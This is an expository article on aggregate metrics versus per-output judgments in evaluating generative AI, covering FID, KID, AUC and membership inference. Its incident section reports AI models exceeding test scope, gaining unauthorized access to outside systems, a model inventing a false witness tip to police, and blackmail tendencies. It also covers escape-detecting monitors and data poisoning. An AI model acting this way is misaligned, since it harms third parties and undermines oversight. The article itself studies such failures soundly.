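# Population-level metrics and per-instance judgments in evaluating generative AI

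## The two levels of evaluation

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, data records or, when it runs as an AI agent, a series of actions. People can evaluate a model at two levels, by scoring it as a whole from a large set of its outputs or by judging its outputs one at a time. These two kinds of evidence support different decisions, and using the wrong kind for a decision causes much confusion.

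Suppose a generator makes 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are bad, an error rate of 2%. A filter that has only this rate to work with must give every output the same 2% chance of being bad, so it cannot rank them. It can only block everything, block nothing or choose at random. If it blocks 200 outputs at random, it will catch about 4 of the bad ones and discard about 196 good ones.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual measure of how well a score ranks things, gives the same result. It is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one good output that the score puts in the right order. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) gives a formula in which a tie counts as one half. The 200 bad and 9,800 good outputs in the example form 1,960,000 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUC is exactly 0.5, which is chance. Even if someone tested a million outputs and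 pinned the rate down to 2.00%, the filter would still do no better than chance.

The 2% is a *population-level metric*, a number computed from a whole set of outputs that describes the model rather than any one output. An *instance-level judgment* is a score or verdict on one output, such as a finding that output 4,117 gives the wrong drug dose. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Xu, Le and Samaras, 2024) uses the terms "model-wise" and "instance-wise" instead, and points out that someone choosing among an image generator's pictures needs the instance-wise kind.

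Some population-level metrics are just instance-level judgments added up. If a grader marks each bad output 1 and each good output 0, the error rate is the mean of the marks. A *decomposable metric* is a population-level metric that equals the average of scores given to single outputs, and an average of per-item grades is the simplest case. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, write it as E[q(x)]: draw outputs x from the generator, score each one with a function q, and take the mean. Anyone who kept the individual marks can go back from the total to the items. (Hu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any total whose terms one can calculate independently of each other, including totals that weight the terms by rank.)

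Other metrics cannot be broken down into scores for individual outputs. Ten thousand copies of one flawless portrait would pass every check on a single image but would be useless as a collection because they have no variety. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much of the real data's variety a generated set covers, calls such coverage "inherently a set-level property", because it depends on how the outputs spread over the real data as well as on the quality of each. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the mean and covariance of image features in a generated set and a real set, cannot be broken down either. One kind of metric can improve while the other worsens. Lee and Kim report that running more sampling steps in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the average of a per-image quality score but made FID worse.

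A population-level metric can also be built from counts on single items. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), score machine translation by counting the word sequences that each translated sentence shares with human reference translations. They then pool the counts over the whole test corpus and apply one brevity penalty to the total, so the BLEU score is not an average of sentence scores. They rejected a separate penalty for each sentence because averaging such penalties would punish length differences in short sentences too harshly.

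### Distributions, embeddings and calibration sets

A *distribution* is everything a source can produce, together with how often it produces each thing. For a die, that is six faces at one sixth each. For an image generator, it includes every picture the model might make. Nobody can list them all, so evaluators work from samples. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the paper that introduced FID, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) reason that a generator should produce data that match the real data, and that any distance between the two distributions can therefore serve as a measure of the model. Such a distance is defined only for a pair of distributions, so a single picture does not have one.

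A measure on distributions can be nearly insensitive to bad outputs. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gives the example of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to real data. If the data have many dimensions, a model that emits white noise 99% of the time and excellent outputs 1% of the time has almost the same log-likelihood as a model whose outputs are always excellent. The noise reduces the probability of the real data to no less than a hundredth, which lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 100, about 4.6, per example, while the log-likelihood of one large image can run to thousands.

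A *feature embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, with similar items getting similar lists. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel. Evaluators instead pass the real and generated items through a *feature extractor*, a network already trained for another purpose, and measure distances between the resulting lists. The Inception network used in FID produces 2,048 numbers per image.

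The choice of extractor matters a lot at both levels. Xu and colleagues report that the rarity score, which measures how unusual a single generated image is, correlates negatively with FID under one extractor (VGG16) and positively under two others (DINO and CLIP). They also ranked generated tissue images with a realism score that relies on VGG16, and could see no difference between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images.

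A *calibration set* is a batch of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known, usually because people graded them. Evaluators use it to turn a raw score into a decision or to correct a systematic error in the score. Someone building a filter for the generator above might have people grade 500 of its outputs, run the filter's score on the same 500, and set the cutoff where it catches 90% of the bad ones. At a 2% error rate, though, the cutoff would be based on only about 10 bad outputs. Using it on later outputs also assumes that they come from the same distribution as the 500. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* mentions statistical methods that use a few human labels to remove the bias of AI graders, but when the model under test is at least as good as its grader, the best such method helps no more than doubling the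 number of human labels would.

### Three objects behind one score

"The model gets this wrong 2% of the time" can refer to the model over all prompts, to the model on one prompt, or (loosely, and wrongly) to one finished output. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, has notation that keeps them apart. Let μ be the model's mean score over all the questions it might face. Let xᵢ be its mean score on question i, over all the answers it might give to that question. The score of one actual answer is then

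sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the luck of that particular draw. The luck is there because language models normally pick each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If xᵢ is 0.7 on a question with right and wrong answers, no answer ever scores 0.7. It scores 1 or 0.

The random part can be large. In Miller's example, the values of xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Two thirds of the variance among single scores is therefore random. An evaluator who wants μ can reduce that part by averaging several answers to each question, but a user who receives only one answer cannot. In this example, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the estimate.

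Tasks with equal average scores may also differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One asks about small tables of data, the other whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions. Knowing which question a model faced would therefore help more in predicting a single result on the table task than on the logic task, a difference the averages don't show. NIST also distinguishes two population-level metrics, accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not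 on the second.

A model may refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on another, so a single test is one draw from a distribution, though people often treat it as the model's only answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls the randomness in word choice). A grading model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Some of this variation comes from the grader, since 5 to 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature zero, where a model should repeat its reply. The models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest models may vary less.

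The whole-model score can also rise while the model gets worse on particular prompts. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 benchmark items, 50 times per item. They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on hard olympiad mathematics rose 7.3 points, yet 6.0% of the items got reliably worse. On an instruction-following test, the average rose 1.9 points, with 11.3% of the items better and 8.3% worse. Shuffling the version labels 1,000 times produced no such changes, so chance is a poor explanation. A business that relied on the kinds of prompts that got worse could reasonably have judged the upgrade a step back.

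### Converting one kind of evidence into the other

Most practical questions about the two levels ask whether evidence of one kind can stand in for the other. There are three such conversions.

Inferring a rate from item verdicts is the easiest inference between the two levels, at least when the verdicts are right and the outputs are a random sample. Miller's standard error for pass-or-fail scores is √(p(1−p)/n). For a rate of 2% in 10,000 outputs, this is 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 1.7% to 2.3%. The formula assumes that items are independent, and it can understate the error when they are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. The rate also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. Xu and Wu found that instruction following fell 3.9 points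 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under a strict checker, but 0.04 points under one that did not penalize surface formatting.

As the opening example shows, the error rate alone cannot distinguish bad outputs from good ones. That requires information that differs from output to output. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs concern drug doses, and 150 of the 200 bad ones are among them. The error rate is then 30% for drug doses and about 0.5% for everything else, and the overall 2% describes neither group. Blocking all 500 would stop 150 bad outputs but also 350 good ones. That may or may not be a good trade, but the topic label alone raises the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.86.

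An automatic score may rank whole systems in the same order as people do and still misjudge individual outputs. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with the ratings of ten native English speakers for five sources of translations, three programs and two humans, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the average scores. In a footnote they add that "scores on individual sentences will often vary from human judgments". A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". Over a corpus, such accidents affect every system about equally and cancel out, but they can still mislead someone deciding whether to publish that one sentence. The same doubt now applies to model judges, the language models that grade or compare outputs.

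### Why the field reports aggregates

Researchers mostly publish averages, originally because automatic scores were quicker and cheaper than human evaluation. Papineni and colleagues wanted such a score for translation because human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. *Anomaly Score* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2023) gives much the same reason for automatic metrics of image quality, which is that asking people is accurate but takes a lot of resources.

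Aggregates also suit the question researchers ask most, whether one model is better than another. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing a model. Miller observes that a test score usually makes sense only next to the scores of other models. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. Models often keep their order from one dataset to another, although their accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. When researchers retrained the main image classifiers of the 2010s from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ as much as possible from the standard ImageNet, the models came out in the same order. The order is less stable on today's benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

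Every benchmark run produces a response and a score for each item, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard these once they have the total. Keeping them is feasible, since the paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Discarding them also limits population-level work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to results from many benchmarks, had to use average scores because many benchmarks provided nothing more detailed. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the analysis, even with the same answers.

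## Deciding whether a safety decision needs a judgment on each output

If a company uses a model to write 10,000 product descriptions, and 2% of them contain an error that costs the company $5, it loses about $1,000. Paying someone $1 to check each description would cost $10,000, so accepting the errors is cheaper. If the model instead recommends drug doses for 10,000 patients, the same error rate means 200 patients get a wrong dose, and the 9,800 correct doses don't help them. Five questions help determine whether an average is good enough for a given decision.

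1. Can gains on some outputs make up for losses on others? For the product descriptions they can, and simple arithmetic settles the matter. Checking pays if p × s × c is greater than r, where p is the error rate, s the share of errors that the checker catches, c the cost of an error and r the cost of one check. The formula needs a price for the harm and some way to repay whoever suffers it.
2. Can anyone undo the act? A business that picks the worse of two models can switch back next month. Nobody can recall a file that strangers have already downloaded, so any judgment on it has to come first.
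3. Can someone select or provoke the worst outputs? If one prompt in 1,000 reliably draws a harmful reply, the average failure rate is 0.1%, but for a person who knows that prompt it is close to 100%. Sometimes it is enough to keep asking, as Larsen's repeated requests showed.
4. Does a particular person deserve a justification? A rejected job applicant can reasonably ask for reasons that concern that applicant, and a low overall error rate may not be one.
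5. Will a later check catch the error before it does harm? A pharmacist who reads every prescription is such a check. Each dose still gets an individual judgment, but the pharmacist makes it.

If the first four answers are all reassuring, a population-level metric is enough. If even one is worrying, someone usually has to judge each output, and the answer to the fifth question determines who does it and when. When no available judge is reliable enough, the remaining option is to narrow what the model may do, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them.

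### Seven decisions

The answers in the table are typical ones, and details can change them.

| Decision | Gains offset losses? | Can anyone undo it? | Can someone pick the worst outputs? | Does a person deserve a reason? | Later check? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models | Usually | Yes | Not at this stage | No | Yes, results in use | Population-level |
| Releasing a model | Partly | Only if the developer hosts it | Yes | Rarely | Filters and monitoring, if hosted | Population-level, including failure rates under attack |
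| Blocking an answer | Depends on the topic | Not once someone has acted on it | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, an expert reader | Instance-level |
| Approving an agent's action | Often not | Often not | Yes, for example with text planted on a web page | Whoever the action affects | Unreliable | Instance-level, before the action |
| Publishing a synthetic patient record | No | No | Yes | Yes, the real patients | No | Instance-level for privacy, population-level for usefulness |
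| Admitting an item to training data | Usually | Easily before training, expensively after | Yes, if outsiders supply data | Sometimes, people in the data | Tests of the trained model | Both |
| Investigating an incident | No | Not the harm | Often the cause | Yes, the people harmed | Sometimes, outside review | Instance-level for what happened, population-level for how often |

Releasing a model is a single decision about all its future outputs, so the decision needs evidence about the model as a whole. Averages over ordinary prompts aren't enough, because some users will deliberately look for prompts that make it fail.

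Agents' actions leave the least time to reconsider. Stopping an action before it runs requires a judgment on that action, which a monthly failure rate cannot provide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

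The cost of a mistake in training data depends on when someone notices it. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025) compare training to baking in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, since nobody can take an ingredient out afterwards. Removing a bad item before training costs almost nothing, while retraining a large model without it can cost millions of dollars.

Responding to an incident takes both a population-level metric and judgments on individual outputs. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate for that setup could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That estimate helps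 in deciding whether to run similar tests again, but finding out what the model did, and to whom, required a close reading of the nine transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This review found the same four cases and no others as severe. That is fewer than one in 100 million, but the low rate does not help the organizations whose systems the models entered. Examining the individual cases did reveal a common cause, since all four happened in tests by one outside partner that had mistakenly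 connected the model to the open internet while telling it that it was in a simulation. Finding the four known cases again is decent but not conclusive evidence that the wide scan misses little, because a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### The false police tip

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and asked the police to get in touch. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything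 destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known of the tip until then.

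On the five questions, the case for judging each action is strong. Thousands of harmless form entries do not offset one invented witness in a murder case. Police can delete a tip but can't recover the hours spent following it, and a false description could cast suspicion on a real person. The victim's family and anyone who fits the description would deserve an explanation. The model invented the tip without anyone provoking it, and a long enough run of random web pages will eventually include a sensitive one. The only later check that stopped the tip was a spam filter, which may have succeeded by luck.

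If the exercise had covered 100,000 pages and this had been the only bad result, the success rate would have been 99.999%. Good results on other tests would not have helped either. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that it has fully removed from newer models a tendency to blackmail people, but a test for blackmail does not measure what a model writes on a tip form.

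Checking this one submission, however, could have been easy. In the message, the model claimed to remember seeing someone on a street, which is false for any language model, and the recipient was a police department. Banning all form submissions would also have worked, but it would have blocked harmless ones such as searches.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Both assessments are reasonable. The tip did little damage, but that was because of a filter outside Anthropic's control, and for more than two months nobody at the company knew that the filter had limited the damage.

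### Privacy and the few people a model exposes

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Learning this can be damaging by itself. Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models*, give the example of a model trained on the genetic data of cancer patients, where finding out that someone's record was used can amount to finding out that they have cancer.

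A membership inference attack gives every record a score. Researchers used to summarize its success by average accuracy on a test with equal numbers of members (records from the training data) and non-members. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues argued for a stricter measure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes. The evaluator sets the cutoff so high that the attack wrongly flags only, say, 0.1% of non-members, and then measures the share of members it still flags.

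The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose two attacks are tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A recognizes 100 members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, so its accuracy is 50.25%. Attack B is right 60% of the time on members and non-members alike, but its correct guesses can't be told apart from its wrong ones. If the cutoff lets through 10 non-members, A picks out about 110 members and B about 15. B has the higher average accuracy, but only A exposes anyone with confidence.

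*ImpMIA* (2025), for example, reports that an attack called GradNorm looked competitive on average measures but failed at low false positive rates. The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages over every cutoff, including ones that flag so many non-members that no attacker would use them.

The stricter measure has since become standard. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links it to recent guidance from the UK's privacy regulator and to the European Union's data protection law, under which it matters whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single out a person. The records that models leak are often outliers, which is another reason not to trust an average.

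The true positive rate is still a population-level metric. A rate of 1% means that an attack can confidently identify one member in a hundred, but the rate doesn't show which one. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) points out that the rate can also understate the risk to the most vulnerable records. Calculating it separately for each record would take too much computation. Evaluators estimate the risk with *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, and they would need about 1,000 of them trained without the record to expect a single false positive at a rate of 0.1%. The paper suggests a per-record AUC as an alternative that takes less computation. It may miss rare leaks, but it captures a person's overall risk fairly well.

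A finding that one person's record is not exposed may also depend on the attack used. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) argues that the weaker of two attacks may still expose a record that the stronger one misses. Anyone who wants to show that an individual record is safe therefore has to try several attacks, and even then can only say that those attacks failed.

Another objection is that the measure exaggerates the danger. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) observes that it ignores how rare membership usually is. Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the people tested are members, the attack's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are members, is 91%. If only one person in a hundred is a member, it drops to about 9%. The objection is fair when an attacker is searching the general public,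 but weaker when the attacker already knows that the target was a patient at the hospital that supplied the data.

The right measure also depends on which mistake is worse. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reserves balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on members and on non-members) for cases where both mistakes are about equally bad. If false accusations are worse, it uses the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. If missed members are worse, as when removing copyrighted works from a dataset, it measures how many non-members the method can correctly rule out while missing almost no members.

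For a hospital that wants to publish synthetic patient records, failing to notice that a patient is exposed is probably the worse mistake. Padariya and colleagues describe attackers who look for synthetic records unusually close to a real one, and others who identify a patient by combining details such as the dates of hospital visits. The hospital can check how close each synthetic record is to real ones, which is also the idea behind authenticity scores. This check will find copies but may miss a patient whom an attacker can identify by combining several records.

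*Differential privacy* offers protection of another kind, by adding noise so that no single person's record can change the results much. In the usual notation, if D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The formula also limits membership inference, since an attack's true positive rate on any one record can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most about 0.27%. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, but it protects every person in the data, including outliers, so the hospital doesn't have to find the vulnerable records first. It usually makes the resulting data less useful.

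### Harms that no single output shows

Suppose someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a surgeon and gets 100 men. Each picture may be fine on its own, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time has no reason to reject any, and blocking a few would still leave only men. Ten pictures are enough to reveal the pattern, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce all men in only about 1 of every 1,000 such sets.

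Mundt and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation which found that OpenAI's video generator Sora tended to give bisexual, asexual and transgender people pink hair. One such video is unremarkable, since plenty of people have pink hair, but the frequency across videos makes it a stereotype.

A change meant to improve a set of outputs can make individual outputs wrong. When Google tried to make the people in its Gemini model's images more diverse, the model produced historically false pictures of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi Germany's army. Someone also has to decide what the set should look like. Pictures of surgeons could match the current profession, the general population or an even split, and inspecting single pictures can't settle which is right.

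Training data poses a similar safety problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass an item-by-item screening and still make a model misaligned. According to the table, training data therefore needs tests of the trained model as well as checks on each item.

### Can a good average justify a decision about one person?

People disagree about whether a system's success over many cases can justify a serious decision about one individual. Those who think it can argue that all such decisions rest on experience with other people. A doctor, for example, interprets a scan based on what similar scans turned out to mean. If a model misjudges 10% of 1,000 job applicants and human interviewers misjudge 20%, then rejecting the model on principle means 100 more wrong decisions, and the people affected by those decisions have a complaint too.

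Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, agree that evidence about a population can inform a forecast about a person, and that interviews need validation as much as models do. But they consider aggregate success alone "insufficient warrant for consequential individual judgment". In their main example, an employer uses a model to predict how long people stay in a job, reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even accurate forecasts would not measure diligence, because people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. The applicant may also differ from past employees in ways that nobody recorded.

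They illustrate the problem of missing information with a standard formula. Suppose university performance depends on test scores (X₁) and school quality (X₂), with true effects β₁ and β₂. A model that leaves out school quality will estimate the effect of test scores as

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

If both variables have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and β₁ is 0.3 and β₂ is 0.4, the model estimates β₁ as 0.5. It can predict well on average across all students, but it overestimates the performance gap between two students from equally good schools by two thirds. It would also be a mistake to read a low score as a limited capacity to learn, because part of the score reflects schooling.

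They also make a moral argument, that dignity requires institutions to treat people as individuals and give them a real chance to contest a system's conclusions about them. Someone who defends averages can reply that a contestable but less accurate process still harms more people. But that reply depends on knowing the error rates, and employers mostly see the performance of people they hired. The 10% in the hiring example might be accurate for past employees but wrong for the kinds of applicants the company has always rejected.

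The two sides are closest on medical screening. Mukundan and colleagues approve of using a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and in a 2016 evaluation the model agreed well with eye specialists. They would still want more evidence before a particular clinic used it to decide on referrals or treatment, since the clinic's patients and image quality may differ from those in the evaluation. So good average performance can support a decision about one person if the system measures what the decision is about and the tests covered people like that person. The employer's retention model doesn't meet the first condition, however accurate its forecasts are.

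## What FID and other population scores measure

Developers of image generators use FID to choose settings, decide when to stop training and show that one model beats another. FID reduces two large sets of images to a single number, where lower is better. This discards most of the information in the images, so the score can only support decisions that don't depend on what was lost.

### From images to one number

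To compute a generator's FID, an evaluator collects many of its images, typically 50,000, and a set of real ones. Each image's 2,048 Inception features make it a point in a high-dimensional space, so each set forms a cloud of points. The evaluator then reduces each cloud to its mean, which lists the average of every feature, and its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The rest of the calculation uses only these means and covariance matrices.

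The next step treats each cloud as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and covariance. FID is the average squared distance that points must travel to turn one bell curve into the other by the cheapest route. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single feature. Let the real data have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the generated data μ₂ and σ₂. A real value can be written as μ₁ + σ₁z, where z is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The cheapest route moves it to the same relative position in the other curve, μ₂ + σ₂z. It travels (μ₁ − μ₂) + (σ₁ − σ₂)z. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, squaring this and averaging over all points leaves

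(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

With many features, the same reasoning gives the formula for FID:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ₁) and Tr(Σ₂) are the total variances of the two clouds. The last term is twice the largest total covariance that any pairing of real and generated points can reach.

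The same method works for other kinds of data with a suitable feature extractor. Video researchers use a network that recognizes human actions. Lee and Kim describe earlier findings that, with this network, a flickering clip can still score well if its individual frames look realistic.

### Why there is no FID for one image

A decomposable metric averages the scores of individual outputs, so an equal mixture of outputs from generators A and B scores midway between the two. FID doesn't work this way. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, generator A always outputs 1, and generator B always outputs −1. For one-dimensional data, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so each generator scores 1 + 1 = 2. An equal mixture of the two has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it scores 0, whereas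 averaging item scores would give 2.

Whether an output improves or worsens the score therefore depends on the rest of the set. Replacing half of B's outputs with 1 improves the score from 2 to 0, but replacing the other half as well brings it back to 2.

FID can also give the same score to generators that pose very different risks. Suppose the real data are again N(0,1). The first generator draws 99% of its outputs from that distribution, but the other 1% all equal 5, a value that real data exceed about once in 3.5 million draws. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 − 0.05² = 1.2375, so its standard deviation is about 1.112. Its score is 0.05² + 0.112², or about 0.015. The second generator copies the real distribution but adds 0.123 to every output. Its standard deviation is 1, like the real data's, so its score is 0.123², also about 0.015.

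If an output of 5 stands for a dangerous drug dose, the first generator produces one in about every 100 outputs. The second produces a value of 5 or more about once in two million outputs. A hospital should reject the first and might accept the second, but it couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

FID can be split by direction in feature space, though not by image. Lee and Kim measured how much of the travel from one cloud to the other runs along each direction. The parts add up to FID over any full set of perpendicular directions. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and got an FID of 14.6. A single direction, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted for 24% of it. Extra sampling steps had raised FID, which puzzled people because single images got better. About two thirds of that rise lay along the same direction, as the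 generator drifted towards simpler pictures than COCO contains. This is useful for a developer to know, but it does not identify any defective image, since there is nothing wrong with a simple picture of one dog.

### Matching the statistics with noise

FID is zero whenever two distributions have the same mean and covariance, however much they differ otherwise. For example, an equal mixture of 1 and −1 scores 0 against a standard normal distribution, even though it only produces those two values. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any real data distribution that varies at all, a different distribution also scores 0. If the real data are not normally distributed, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is one example. If they are, a set of suitably scaled coin flips also scores 0, as in the mixture above.

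Chen then exploited this by starting with 512 small images of random noise and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, much better than the 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs.

The comparison gives the noise some advantage, because Chen tuned it to the same reference set used to compute the score, while the photographs were an independent sample. An ordinary generator would also be very unlikely to produce such images by accident. Another of Chen's tests removes the noise's advantage by drawing fresh samples from an artificial distribution with two clusters, whose mean and covariance match those of real image features. With 2,000 samples per set, the artificial features scored 24.5, against 24.3 when Chen compared real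 features with other real features. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99, so the larger samples still did not distinguish the artificial features from real ones.

### Sample size

FID also depends strongly on the number of images. Two samples from one source should score 0, but in the same figures, real features scored 24.3 against real features with 2,000 samples and 1.99 with 25,000. Finite samples differ by chance in their means and covariances, and because FID squares these differences, they add up instead of cancelling out. With one feature, two samples of n values from the same bell curve with variance 1 score about 3/n on average. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix alone has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate.

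An FID from 5,000 images is therefore not comparable with one from 50,000. Using the same number of images for every model helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the size of the error also depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) point out in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They extrapolate from finite samples to the score that an infinite sample would get, relying on the error shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it does in Chen's figures.

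In small samples, the error in FID can favour a generator that has lost variety. When Chen pulled 2,500 sets of real image features 10% closer to their mean, FID was 19.43, slightly better than the 19.50 for unchanged features. With 200 samples per set and fewer features, FID was higher for a severe loss of spread than for a mild one in only 27 of 100 trials, when chance would give about 50.

### KID

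The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed, starts from the same Inception features but compares images in pairs. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two images with features x and y, where d is the number of features:

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

If x and x′ are two real images and y and y′ two generated ones, then

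KID = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

KID is low when real and generated images resemble each other about as much as the images within each set do. Unlike FID, it has an estimator that is right on average at any sample size. Bińkowski and colleagues found that with 2,000 images, KID estimates were essentially zero while FID was still large.

With one feature, KID equals 3a² + 3b² + c², where a, b and c are the differences between the two sets in the averages of x, x² and x³. The cubes give extreme values more weight than they have in FID, so the generator with 1% of its outputs at 5 scores 1.74, while the one shifted by 0.123 scores 0.18. But a generator shifted by 0.36 would also score 1.74, so a KID value doesn't show whether a generator produces gross failures either.

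Like FID, KID can miss differences between distributions, although it compares averages up to the third order and FID only up to the second. KID is zero whenever all these averages match, whether there is one feature or many. Chen's noise images got a KID of about −0.00005, which is effectively zero (an unbiased estimate can fall slightly below it). An unbiased estimate can also be insensitive. With 100 samples of 100 features, KID detected a loss of spread of up to 25% in fewer than a quarter of Chen's trials.

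### Averaging scores across hospitals

Suppose several hospitals want to compare image generators using all their patients' scans, but privacy rules forbid pooling the scans. Each hospital could score the generators on its own scans and share only the scores. In *On the Distributed Evaluation of Generative Models*, Wang, Farnia and colleagues (2023) proved that averaging these scores ranks the generators in the same order as the pooled data would when the metric is KID, but not always when it is FID.

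In a small example, one hospital's data all equal −1 and another's all equal 1. One generator always outputs 0, a value neither hospital has recorded, while another outputs −1 and 1 equally often, which exactly matches the pooled data.

| Generator | FID, averaged | FID, pooled | KID, averaged | KID, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

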